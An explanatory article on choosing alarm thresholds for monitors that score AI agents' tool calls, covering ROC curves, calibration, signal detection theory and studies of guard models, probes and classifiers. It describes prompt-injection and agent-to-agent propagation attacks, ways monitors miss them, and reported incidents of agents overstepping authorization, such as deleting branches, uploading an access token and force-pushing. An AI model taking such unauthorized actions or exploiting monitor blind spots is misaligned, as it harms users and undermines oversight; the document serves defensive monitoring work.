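# Setting decision thresholds when safe and unsafe AI agent actions receive similar scores

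## What does a threshold on an agent's actions decide?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool counts as one action, whether it is a shell command, an email, a payment or an edit to a file. Most actions are harmless, but an agent can do damage even without malice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own log. In one, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

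The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve every action, but people tire of it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one obviously dangerous command partway through a session, and only 13.6% refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

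A monitor scores each action an agent proposes for how likely it is to be unsafe, with a higher score meaning more suspicious. The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor raises an alarm, which may block the action or send it for review. Someone sets the threshold in advance, and the monitor then applies it to thousands of actions that nobody looks at.

### From an action to a score

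A monitor often can't tell from a command alone whether it is safe. For example, a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the reviewer that Gomes and McPeak built for the code editor Cursor. This reviewer can open the script before deciding.

Developers disagree about how much context to give a monitor. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes tool outputs because they can contain hostile instructions. The reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex does receive relevant tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. Differences in context alone can therefore lead two monitors to score the same action differently.

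The score usually comes from one of three kinds of system. One is a trained classifier, which outputs the probability that the action is unsafe. Guard models, for example, are language models trained to label text "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of the label "unsafe" is the score.

Another kind of monitor is an ordinary language model prompted to give a rating. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) asked a model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely an agent was to comply with an instruction that an attacker had planted in text the agent read. Some monitors of this kind don't give a number. The first pass of Anthropic's classifier, for example, answers only yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". The wording of that prompt acts as the threshold, and engineers move it by changing the wording.

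The remaining kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest version. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces a list of numbers x. The probe multiplies these by learned weights w, averages the results over all n tokens, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

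score = σ( b + (1/n) · Σ w·x )

The system intervenes when a probe's score, computed from the model's activations, exceeds a threshold τ. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues tested cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers they were compared with. Those probes screen user inputs to Gemini for signs of cyberattack. A probe can also read an agent's activations just before a tool call. In the design of *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the system uses that reading to allow the call, send it for review, run it in a sandbox (a restricted environment), or block it.

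### Two errors, counted on twenty actions

A monitor with a threshold can err by flagging a safe action, which is a false alarm, or by letting an unsafe one through, which is a miss. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe actions that the monitor flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unsafe actions that it lets through. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of unsafe actions that it flags, so the miss and detection rates add up to one.

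Suppose a monitor scores ten safe and ten unsafe actions as follows.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Unsafe | 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

The unsafe actions score higher on the whole, but the groups overlap. The safe action at 0.80 might be a mass deletion that the user really did ask for. The unsafe one at 0.25 might be a routine-looking upload of code that happens to go to a public site. Three thresholds give these counts:

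| Threshold | Safe actions flagged | Unsafe actions missed | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 7 | 0% | 30% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that a threshold produces. To catch every unsafe action here, an operator must also flag six in ten safe ones. Flagging no safe actions means missing seven of the ten unsafe ones.

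The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every operating point, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls from above 0.95, where nothing raises an alarm, each unsafe action it passes moves the curve up by a tenth and each safe action moves it right by a tenth. At 0.60, a safe and an unsafe action tie, so the curve moves up and right at the same time. A monitor that separated the two groups perfectly would produce a curve that runs straight up to the top left corner and then across. Random scores would, on average, produce the diagonal.

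The area under this curve, the AUROC, has a second meaning that is easier to hold on to. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe action scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(unsafe score > safe score) + ½ · P(unsafe score = safe score)

Ten safe and ten unsafe actions make a hundred pairs of one safe and one unsafe action. The unsafe action scores higher in 82 of them, the two tie in one, and the safe action scores higher in 17. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 0.825.

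Real monitors have the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The cautious first pass blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. Adding a second pass, which reasons at length about whatever the first pass flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Fifty-two actions is a small sample for estimating a miss rate, but one would expect false alarms to fall and misses to rise, because the system now blocks an action only if it fails both checks.

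An error rate per action can also understate how often errors affect the person using the agent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how false alarms accumulate when one task contains many chances for them. At 5% per action, and assuming independent alarms, a harmless task of ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a task of twenty has a 64% chance.

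### Ranking, probability and operating point

Three properties of a monitor are easy to run together. Ranking is whether unsafe actions score above safe ones, and the AUROC measures it. Probability calibration is whether the scores are right when taken as probabilities: of all the actions that score about 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be unsafe. The operating point is the pair of error rates at the threshold actually in use. (Engineers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold, by which they mean choosing it on a set of examples kept aside for that purpose. That is a separate job from getting the probabilities right.)

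The twenty scores above appear well calibrated, though the sample is too small to be sure. The six highest scores average 0.825, and five of those six actions are unsafe. The six lowest average 0.175, and one of those six actions is unsafe. Even so, no threshold separates the safe actions from the unsafe ones. When scores are calibrated, about one in five actions scored 0.8 is safe, but an operator can't tell which from the score alone.

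If every score is squared, the actions stay in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUROC do not change. But the scores are no longer accurate as probabilities. The six lowest average about 0.04, although one of those six actions is unsafe. A threshold left at 0.60 now gives one false alarm and seven misses, instead of two false alarms and three misses. Moving the threshold to 0.36, the square of 0.60, restores the original operating point.

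Something like this seems to happen with real guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on ranking and on F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and reaches 100 when there are no errors. On a set of real user prompts, the mid-sized version of Qwen3Guard had the best ranking score, 90.5 out of 100 (on a measure related to AUROC), but an F1 of only 69.0. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, ranked the prompts less well, at 84.5, but had an F1 of 77.6. Its probabilities were also closer to the truth on average across the benchmarks. Most likely, 0.5 was a poor threshold for Qwen3Guard on those prompts, and a different one could partly close the gap in F1.

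Gao found a case that looks harder to fix. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a tool returns, and the monitor was a probe that had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.92. Gao then set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% and grouped the attempts into cases of up to ten. The probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This result is weak evidence by itself, because the probe was a secondary variant and 38 cases is just below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. In better-supported results on two other data sets, neither of them about agents' actions, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 also missed many of their targets, detecting 64% and 72% at the 5% setting.

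The AUROC summarizes performance across every threshold, including those that would flag half of all safe actions, while an operator who can tolerate few false alarms works only at the far left edge of the ROC curve. The AUROC can even fall while performance at that edge improves. In an exploratory run, Gao trained a monitor to do well there, and its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918 while detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A second attempt, aimed at the 5% setting, made detection much worse, so this training method is not reliable. Still, the first run shows that an AUROC cannot replace the error rates at a stated threshold.

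### Blocking beforehand and reviewing afterwards

Sinha points out that a monitor is more useful if it flags an agent's decision to send an email before the call than if it first reacts after the email has been sent. Some systems do review actions afterwards. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion and alerts staff to suspicious ones. Later review works for edits that can be undone and can limit the damage from those that can't, but it can't take back a payment. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. When Anthropic had Claude classify a large sample of tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible.

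The effects of false alarms and misses depend on whether the review happens before or after the action. A false alarm in a later review takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A false alarm before the action interrupts legitimate work, although good design can reduce the disruption. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. All but 720 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer denied seven of the 720, and in four of those seven cases the agent continued by a safer route without interrupting anyone. If a review before the action misses a harmful one, the harm happens unless another safeguard stops it.

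A monitor that judges early also has less evidence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) consists of 1,000 machine-written action sequences, half of which lead up to something unethical. A monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one. Human annotators averaged an F1 of 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the researchers dropped the weakest annotators. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored between 0.18 and 0.26.

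No threshold fully separates the safe actions from the unsafe ones, but an operator who wants to block actions in advance still has to choose one. On the twenty actions above, thresholds of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65 each produce five mistakes, the fewest possible. The mix shifts from four false alarms and one miss at 0.40 to one false alarm and four misses at 0.65. A threshold of 0.55, where the two error rates are equal (a point that designers of biometric systems often quote), produces six mistakes. The operator can't choose by counting mistakes alone, because leaking a customer database does far more harm than needlessly blocking a command, and because unsafe actions are far rarer in real use than in this sample, where they make up half.

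## Why do safe and unsafe actions receive similar scores?

One of the safe actions above scored 0.80, and it might have been a mass deletion that the user had asked for. If a web page had told the agent to delete the same files, the command would have been identical but unsafe to run. A monitor that reads only the command has no basis for scoring the two differently.

### The same command, with and without permission

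An agent under attack may take only ordinary steps, such as opening a configuration file and sending a request to an outside address, whereas harmful text from a chatbot is often obviously harmful. *AIRGuard* (2026), which proposes checking an agent's authority before each action, calls it "authority confusion" when an attacker's text leads an agent to misuse its legitimate access.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested whether monitors respond to permission when nothing else changes. Ray took the decisive tool call from each of 97 user tasks and 26 attacker tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions described earlier, and built two records around each call. Both records contained the same call, the same instruction asking for it, and the same second piece of text. Only the user could authorize the call, so in the authorized record the instruction came from the user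 and the second text came from a tool. In the unauthorized record, Ray swapped the two sources.

Three small language models then scored each call's risk. Ray measured paired concordance, the share of pairs in which the unauthorized call scored higher than its authorized twin, with ties counting as half. A monitor that received only the call would get exactly 0.5, because the two calls are identical.

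| Model size (parameters) | Unauthorized call scored higher | Tied | Authorized call scored higher | Paired concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

Every record stated where the instruction came from, but only the largest model used that fact consistently. The measure compares each unauthorized call only with its own twin, so even a result of 0.967 does not mean that one threshold would separate the two groups. For example, an unauthorized calendar invitation can score above its twin and still score below an authorized bank transfer. Ray cautions that the pairs test sensitivity to a stated source and do not estimate accuracy on real agents' records.

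In another test, Ray gave 23 models only the text of AgentDojo's instructions, 97 from users and 35 from attackers, without the history that would show who wrote them. The AUROCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Several of the attackers' instructions that scored low had no wording that revealed their source. Models from seven vendors also agreed with one another more than with the benchmark's labels. Perhaps the models rated how risky a request looked, while the labels recorded who made it. Ray had no panel of human annotators to confirm this, so the models may instead be making the same mistakes.

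### When the user's consent is unclear

In Ray's pairs, the user either asked for the exact call or did not. Real users are vaguer, so a monitor has to judge what their words authorize. In March 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of overreaching actions that its classifier had let through. In most of the misses examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push, which overwrites a code repository's history, but had mistaken something the user said for consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), which does not mention force-pushing. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It has since strengthened the system, which it made the default in August 2026, so the analysis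 describes an earlier version.

The classifier's instructions already set a fairly strict standard for consent. Under this standard, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. An even stricter standard would block more of what users want. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Because the classifier does not receive tool outputs, it cannot distinguish a job identifier the agent found in a search from one it made up.

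In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 128 requests to test this kind of ambiguity. A request may authorize the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4819-x, a near neighbor in the same list. The wording ranges from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". When the requests concerned high-impact systems instead of low-impact ones, Anthropic's classifier blocked a larger share of both unauthorized and authorized actions, as one would expect if it responded more readily to danger than to authorization. Misses did not rise steadily as the wording grew vaguer, which is some evidence against vagueness as the main cause, but the benchmark was too small to be conclusive.

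### When the score measures a proxy

Some monitors score something easier to measure instead of consent. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied one of these, a public classifier called DonkeyRail that uses copied text as evidence that instructions are spreading from agent to agent. For each reply an agent drafts, DonkeyRail measures overlap with the records the agent had read, using BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which researchers devised to grade translations and summaries. A logistic formula turns the three measures into a score between 0 and 1.

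Xiao ran a test on a relay of three email agents. The first agent received nine harmless records, one planted record, and a message with a ticket number and a request to acknowledge a meeting. The planted record contained instructions to add seven to the ticket number, print the result on a separate line, and pass the procedure on in the reply. The second agent received that reply as one of its records, along with a new ticket number, and the third agent received the second's reply in the same way. Xiao counted the first reply as propagating the procedure if both later agents printed the right result for their own ticket numbers. Every ticket number was new, so copying an old answer did not count. Xiao used 72 versions of the procedure, including paraphrases, reordered clauses and an encoded form.

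For comparison, Xiao collected legitimate replies from four tasks: acknowledging a message, quoting a record word for word, paraphrasing one, and reusing one as a template. The user had explicitly asked for the copying, and the records were harmless. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, played the agents, and each wrote 192 legitimate replies for setting a threshold and another 192 for testing it.

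Luna produced 19 propagating replies and Sol produced none. The first threshold was DonkeyRail's default of 0.5. Xiao chose the second threshold separately for each model so that at most three of the 192 calibration replies would raise an alarm, and none did. The test replies used new request templates and record formats.

| Model | Threshold | Propagating replies detected | Legitimate replies flagged |
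|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.5 | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 |
| Luna | Calibrated | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 |
| Sol | 0.5 | None to detect | 98 of 192 |
| Sol | Calibrated | None to detect | 69 of 192 |

At a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgments and two of each model's 48 paraphrases. Nearly all the false alarms came from replies that quoted text or reused a template. DonkeyRail flagged every such reply that contained all the requested text, 30 for Luna and 93 for Sol. Blocking every flagged reply would have reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from 122 to 90 for Luna and from 188 to 93 for Sol.

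Some propagating replies shared little text with the planted record. One scored 0.013, yet the next two agents, given tickets 812170 and 812207, each printed a number 7 higher (812177 and 812214). Raising Luna's threshold therefore eliminated ten of the eleven detections, while some authorized quotations still triggered alarms. The AUROC for distinguishing propagating from legitimate replies was 0.644. In an earlier run with different legitimate tasks, it was 0.408, so legitimate replies tended to score as more suspicious than propagating ones.

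Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks involved heavy copying, so the share of false alarms does not predict what would happen with ordinary email. All the attacks also carried the same arithmetic procedure. But the errors occur because the score measures copying. An instruction can spread without copying, and copying is not a sign that anything is wrong, so no threshold on copying can prevent both missed attacks and false alarms.

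DonkeyRail had achieved an AUROC of 0.998 on its own test data. Nobody had recorded what later agents did in that data, and the labels matched whether a reply contained a particular phrase about roleplay, which appeared in none of Luna's propagating replies.

A short proof by Xiao shows how little a high AUROC against proxy labels guarantees. Take scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proxy label that is positive whenever the score exceeds 0.5. The AUROC against the proxy is 1. Now suppose that the true label matches the proxy in a random share *a* of cases and is the opposite in the rest. Draw one truly unsafe case and one truly safe case. The unsafe case falls in the upper half of the scores with probability *a*, and the safe case falls in the lower half with probability *a*. Both happen with probability *a*², and the unsafe case then always scores higher. With probability 2*a*(1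 − *a*) the two cases fall in the same half, and the unsafe one scores higher half the time. Adding these gives

AUROC = *a*² + ½ · 2*a*(1 − *a*) = *a*

With *a* at 0.6, a monitor with a perfect AUROC against the proxy has an AUROC of 0.6 against the behavior that matters. The proof doesn't show that proxies usually fail. Xiao also shows that the two AUROCs must be close if the proxy and the true label produce similar distributions of scores, but checking this requires both labels on the same examples.

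A score based on cause and effect can fail in a similar way. Some guardrails estimate how much support for an action comes from the user's request and how much from outside text by removing each in turn and measuring how far the support drops. They treat an action as suspicious if its support comes mainly from outside text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) reconstructs such a score and applies it to 24 matched cases. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user may supply Alice's account number or let the agent look it up, and the transfer is the same either way.

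When the agent looked the value up, both language models that Ahad and colleagues used for scoring rated the authorized action as more suspicious in all 24 cases. Replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one, such as a transfer to Mallory, also raised the suspicion score, but on average by only about half as much. Thresholds that flagged none of the authorized actions caught 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with one model and 18 of 48 with the other. The cases were constructed to isolate the problem and don't show how often it arises in use, but they do show that where an agent got its information is poor evidence of whether the user agreed to the action.

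Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that reasons about the influential text and applies written rules. It flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of 24 authorized ones when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but it flagged all 24 actions of each kind when the text conflicted with the request. AgentWatcher appears to have responded to the conflicting instruction whether or not the agent had followed it.

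Better measures of copying or influence would still leave some cases undecidable. Xiao points out that if two situations look identical to a monitor and only one is authorized, any fixed rule gets one of them wrong, and random guessing is right half the time on average. Xiao built 64 such pairs, in which an agent summarizes a contact's details. The task, record and reply were identical within each pair, but a policy stored elsewhere allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A monitor without the policy got 64 of the 128 decisions right, while one that used the policy got all 128 right.

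### When scores bunch at zero and one

A monitor may receive all the relevant facts and still give most actions one of two scores. The clearest evidence comes from content moderation rather than agents' actions. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before judging whether text or images are harmful. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless items, the guard's detection rate fell by about 90%.

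Suppose a monitor gives a score of 1 to 80 of 100 unsafe actions and to 50 of 1,000 safe ones, and a score of 0 to everything else. Every threshold above 0 and up to 1 flags the same 130 actions, giving a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If an operator can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 1%, any threshold that meets this limit flags nothing. Flagging a random fifth of the actions that score 1 would meet the limit but catch only about 16 of the unsafe actions. Rescaling the scores would not help, because actions with equal scores would still have equal scores.

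*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found the same bunching in a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters. With reasoning turned on, most of its safety scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9. The probability of a positive verdict rose steadily as the model reasoned, even when the verdict was a false alarm. Presumably, by the time such a model gives its verdict, the text it has written already supports one answer, and the score reflects how well the verdict fits that text. Reasoning did improve the model's overall accuracy, so an operator who never needs to move the threshold may still prefer to keep reasoning on.

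Running the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts would probably do little to produce finer scores, since generating the reasoning again in Na's tests changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, gives a probability without reasoning first, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. The two guards differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison does not prove that reasoning causes the bunching. Neither paper tested monitors that reason about an agent's actions, though their scores could bunch in the same way.

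### Missing context and disputed labels

Some safe and unsafe actions receive similar scores because the monitor lacks a fact that would distinguish them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that did what the user had asked but also did damage. One ran a compiled deployment tool that overwrote the project's source code with a comment, and the other ran a database migration that also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both. The paper's own system runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of its effects. The approver blocked both commands because the reports showed the overwritten file and a database that had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then finished both tasks safely. The reports raised the cost of approval from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

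Adding context doesn't always help. When Anthropic also gave its classifier the agent's own messages and the tool outputs, it performed worse on real overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and made it easier for the agent's account to influence the decision. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses but led the classifier to block things users had plainly asked for. Extra information can worsen the decisions of a particular model with a particular prompt, even though, as Ray notes, it cannot worsen the best possible test.

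Scores also overlap because people disagree about which actions are safe. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labeled 160 complete records of agents at work as safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 128 (80%). A monitor that perfectly reproduced one annotator's labels would be marked wrong on the other 32 if judged by the second annotator's. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three annotators judge the safety of 84 actions, and they were unanimous on 70. It also dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and contained no clear request from the user. Removing such cases makes a benchmark less ambiguous, but it also excludes some of the actions that would be hardest for a monitor to classify in real use.

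Language models also differ in how they label safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models as annotators on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot responses, and every pair differed on 10% to 20% of the labels.

Annotators seem to disagree less often when they have a written rule. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), annotators received a specific safety criterion with each case, and two of them disagreed on only 6 of 216 records. The cases differ from those in the other benchmarks, so the rule may not fully explain the agreement. A rule can also leave some cases unclear. Ji and colleagues defined authorization mechanically, by ticket number, owner and environment, but a human annotator and the language model applying this definition still disagreed on 6 of 50 actions. In some of those cases, the agent had changed the right job by editing a file instead of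 using the proper command, and the annotator and the model disagreed on whether that made the action unsafe.

An operator can find out why a monitor gives safe and unsafe actions similar scores by asking two people to judge whether each action is safe, using the full record and the written policy. If the two people agree, the monitor lacks information or uses it badly, and a better monitor could separate the actions. If they disagree, someone has to decide what the policy requires before an error rate on those actions is much use.

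## How good can any threshold be when scores overlap?

Even when everyone agrees which actions are unsafe, a monitor's scores for safe and unsafe actions can overlap, and the amount of overlap limits how well any threshold can separate them. A simple model for calculating this limit, from signal detection theory, assumes that the two sets of scores follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width.

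### Two normal curves

Let the safe scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the unsafe scores have mean d′ ("d-prime") and the same standard deviation. The separation d′ is then the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.645) = 0.95. A threshold at t gives

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

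miss rate = Φ(t − d′)

Suppose an operator can tolerate a false alarm rate of α. The threshold must then sit at z, the point where Φ(z) = 1 − α. For 1% false alarms, z is 2.326. The share of unsafe scores above that point is

detection rate = Φ(d′ − z)

*Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* gives the same formula, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + d′), for the whole ROC curve.

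The two error rates are equal when the threshold lies halfway between the means, at d′/2, because each curve then has the same share on the wrong side:

EER = Φ(−d′/2)

For the AUROC, draw one unsafe and one safe action at random and subtract the safe score from the unsafe one. The difference follows a normal curve with mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The unsafe action scores higher whenever the difference is positive, which gives

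AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

| Separation d′ | AUROC | EER | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 40.1% | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 30.9% | 9.2% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 15.9% | 37.2% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 6.7% | 75.0% | 91.2% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.921 (d′ = 2), a threshold that flags only 1% of safe actions misses almost two thirds of unsafe ones. Catching 99% of unsafe actions would require flagging 62.8% of safe ones. Keeping both error rates at 1% requires a d′ of 4.65, or an AUROC of 0.9995.

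Scores between 0 and 1 can't be exactly normal, but the model can still apply. Rescaling scores without changing their order doesn't change the ROC curve, so the model only requires that some such rescaling turn both groups into normal curves of equal width. The twenty actions scored earlier had an AUROC of 0.825, which under the model corresponds to a separation of about 1.3 and an EER of 25%. Their actual EER was 30%, about as close as one could expect from so few actions.

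### The best use of the available information

Could a cleverer rule than a threshold do better with the same scores? In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result that answers this. Let x be whatever the monitor knows about an action. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable x is for an unsafe action than for a safe one:

L(x) = p(x given unsafe) / p(x given safe)

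The best rule flags an action when L(x) exceeds a constant c, chosen so that the false alarm rate is α. No other rule with the same or a lower false alarm rate catches more unsafe actions.

The proof is short. Take a rival rule with the same false alarm rate and ignore the actions on which the two rules agree. Call the actions that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags A, and those that only the rival flags B. Since the false alarm rates are equal, A and B contain the same share of safe actions, s. Every action in A has a ratio of at least c, so A contains at least c × s of the unsafe actions. Every action in B has a ratio of at most c, so B contains at most c × s of them. The rival therefore can't come out ahead. (If many actions have a ratio of exactly c, the best rule flags a random portion of them to use up the allowance of false alarms.)

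For two normal curves of equal width, L(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2), which rises steadily with the score. A single threshold is therefore the best rule that uses only the score, and the table shows the best results such a rule can achieve.

*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* notes that ranking actions by the likelihood ratio L(x) also gives the lowest expected cost, whatever the cost of each error. The operator can therefore rank actions before settling those costs. Ranking by the probability that an action is unsafe gives the same order, because the odds that an action is unsafe equal the base-rate odds multiplied by L(x). A monitor that estimated this probability perfectly from all the available facts would separate safe from unsafe actions as well as those facts allow.

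A score summarizes the full record, so the best rule based on the score may be worse than the best rule based on the record. Combining monitors can therefore help even if they all read the same text. On instructions from AgentDojo, Ray found an AUROC of 0.814 for the best single language model, 0.828 when averaging the scores of two models, and 0.839 when averaging three. Ray did not test whether these small gains were due to chance.

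Probes can help for a similar reason. A model computes its activations from the text it reads, so, as Gao points out, they contain no information about the outcome that the full text lacks. An ideal reader would need no probe, but real monitors miss some of what the text contains. In one of Gao's tests, adding activations to a monitor based on the words of a prompt raised detection from 38% to 64% with the same limit on false alarms.

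How far real monitors fall short of the limit is hard to measure because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for most actions. Xu (2026) avoided this problem in *The Oversight Gap* by testing monitors on a family of data leaks for which the best possible accuracy can be calculated exactly. With equal numbers of leaking and clean cases, it is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two kinds of case produce identical evidence and 1 when their evidence never overlaps. Nine language-model monitors matched the limit of 50% at TV = 0. At TV = 1, where the limit is 100%, they averaged only 60.9%, although a 20-line program got every case right.

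An overlap in a monitor's scores doesn't prove that the evidence itself is ambiguous, but sometimes it is. For example, you can tell whether one customer's data has influenced another customer's session only by comparing two runs. When Xu asked monitors to imagine the second run, they stayed at chance, at 50.4%. The same rule reached 90.0% when it was applied to an actual second run.

Comparing the outputs of two runs has its own trade-off when harmless runs also vary. In Xu's tests, comparing only a narrow part of the output missed 98.6% of leaks that occurred outside that part, while comparing a broad part flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

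### When a higher score is not more suspicious

A single cut on the raw score is the best rule only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. It may not. Suppose a monitor gives its highest scores to commands that look alarming, such as mass deletions, and users have in fact asked for many of these:

| Score | Share of safe actions | Share of unsafe actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
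| 0 to 0.25 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10% | 30% | 3 |

Suppose the operator can tolerate 5% false alarms, and that within each band the score doesn't help separate safe from unsafe actions. Flagging everything above 0.75 would produce 10% false alarms, so a threshold on the raw score can cover only half of the top band, and it catches 15% of unsafe actions. Flagging only the band from 0.50 to 0.75 also produces 5% false alarms but catches 40% of unsafe actions. If the operator can tolerate 15% false alarms, either method can cover both bands and catch 70%.

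The remedy is to replace each score with an estimate of its likelihood ratio and set the threshold on that estimate. Every score band needs enough labeled actions, or the new ranking will mostly reflect noise. A rule that treats the highest scores more leniently is also risky, because an attacker who knew about it could try to make an action look more alarming.

The same problem arises with two normal curves of different widths. *Single-Cell Measurements and Modeling and Computation of Decision-Making Errors* shows, for signals inside cells, that the best rule then comes from a quadratic equation, which can have two solutions. If unsafe scores spread more widely than safe ones, both very high and very low scores point to an unsafe action. If they spread less widely, the most suspicious scores form a band, and scores above it are less suspicious.

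Taken literally, the second case implies that at a low enough false alarm rate, a single threshold does worse than flagging actions at random, so the ROC curve dips below the diagonal. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, which concerns simulated ratings of medical images, reports that such dips do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data. The dips may well be a product of the normal model rather than something an operator will see in practice.

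### Equal AUROCs, different detection

Differences in width matter much more for another reason. Let the unsafe scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, while the safe scores keep mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formulas in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* then become

detection rate = Φ((μ − z)/σ)

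AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

One can choose μ for each σ so that the AUROC stays at 0.921. Three such monitors detect the following shares of unsafe actions:

| Width of unsafe scores (σ) | Mean (μ) | At 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.1% | 6.8% | 44.9% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 13.8% | 37.2% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 3.16 | 51.4% | 66.2% | 77.6% | 87.7% |

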